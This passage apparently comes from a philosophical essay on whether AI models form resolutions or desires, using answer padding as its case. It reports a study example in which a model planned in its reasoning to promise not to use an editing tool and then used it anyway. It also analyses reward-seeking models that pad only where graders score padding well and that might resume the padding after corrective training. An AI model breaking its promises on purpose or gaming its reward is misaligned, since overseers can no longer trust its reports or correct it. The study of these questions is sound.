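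An assistant would come closest to making a resolution if, having already written too much, it promised to keep its next answer to one line. The promise stays in the conversation and can influence the next reply, but it is a resolution only if it reflects an intention. Researchers could compare the next answer with and without the promise in the conversation. If the length didn't change, there would be little reason to think the assistant had resolved anything. If the promise usually shortened answers but the learned tendency toward length sometimes prevailed, Holton's description of weakness of will would fit better. An assistant that broke its promise so that it could warn about a dangerous interaction between two medicines would have a good reason, so it wouldn't count as weak-willed.

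A model can also break a promise deliberately. In one example that Højmark and colleagues selected, the model planned in its reasoning to promise not to use the editing tool and then use it anyway, so it had no resolution to revise.

### Two assistants with equal excess

Two hypothetical assistants each answer 50 opinion questions and 50 arithmetic problems, all with a request for brevity. The first adds 80 unneeded words to each opinion answer, where padding would score well, and none to the arithmetic. The second adds 40 to every answer, so both average 40 unneeded words per answer.

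The second assistant's padding looks like habit, since it doesn't depend on whether padding is rewarded. The first assistant's padding looks strategic, but preference training could produce the same pattern in an assistant that had no representation of reward, because rewards depend on the prompt. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) argues that very different motives can produce behavior that training rewards highly. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that behavior which exploits a reward might come from reward-seeking, an attempt to appear successful, or a mix of other drives.

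The two versions of the first assistant would behave differently if both learned, from documents like those Højmark and colleagues used, that graders now reward short answers to opinion questions and long answers to arithmetic questions. The table gives the number of unneeded words per answer in this invented case.

| Assistant | Opinion, before | Arithmetic, before | Opinion, after | Arithmetic, after |
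|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pads where it scores well, from habit | 80 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Pads where it scores well, to get the score | 80 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Pads everywhere | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Only the assistant in the middle row changes its behavior to suit its new beliefs, so it is the one that most plausibly has a desire on the account that involves belief. But it wants a high score, and it stops writing at length wherever short answers score higher. The assistant that pads everywhere would more plausibly want length itself, but only if it found new ways to be long when users blocked the old ones. On Schroeder's account, none of the three desires length after release. Word counts also can't show that any of them is weak-willed, because they don't measure its judgments or resolutions.

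The difference would matter to a developer trying to stop the padding. Enough training on short answers might break a habit, if it covered the situations that trigger the habit. The assistant that pursues the score would also write less once it learned that short answers scored higher. But Højmark and colleagues warn that training against a reward-seeker's bad behavior may change only its beliefs about what earns reward in particular settings. It could then start padding again wherever it expected long answers to score higher.
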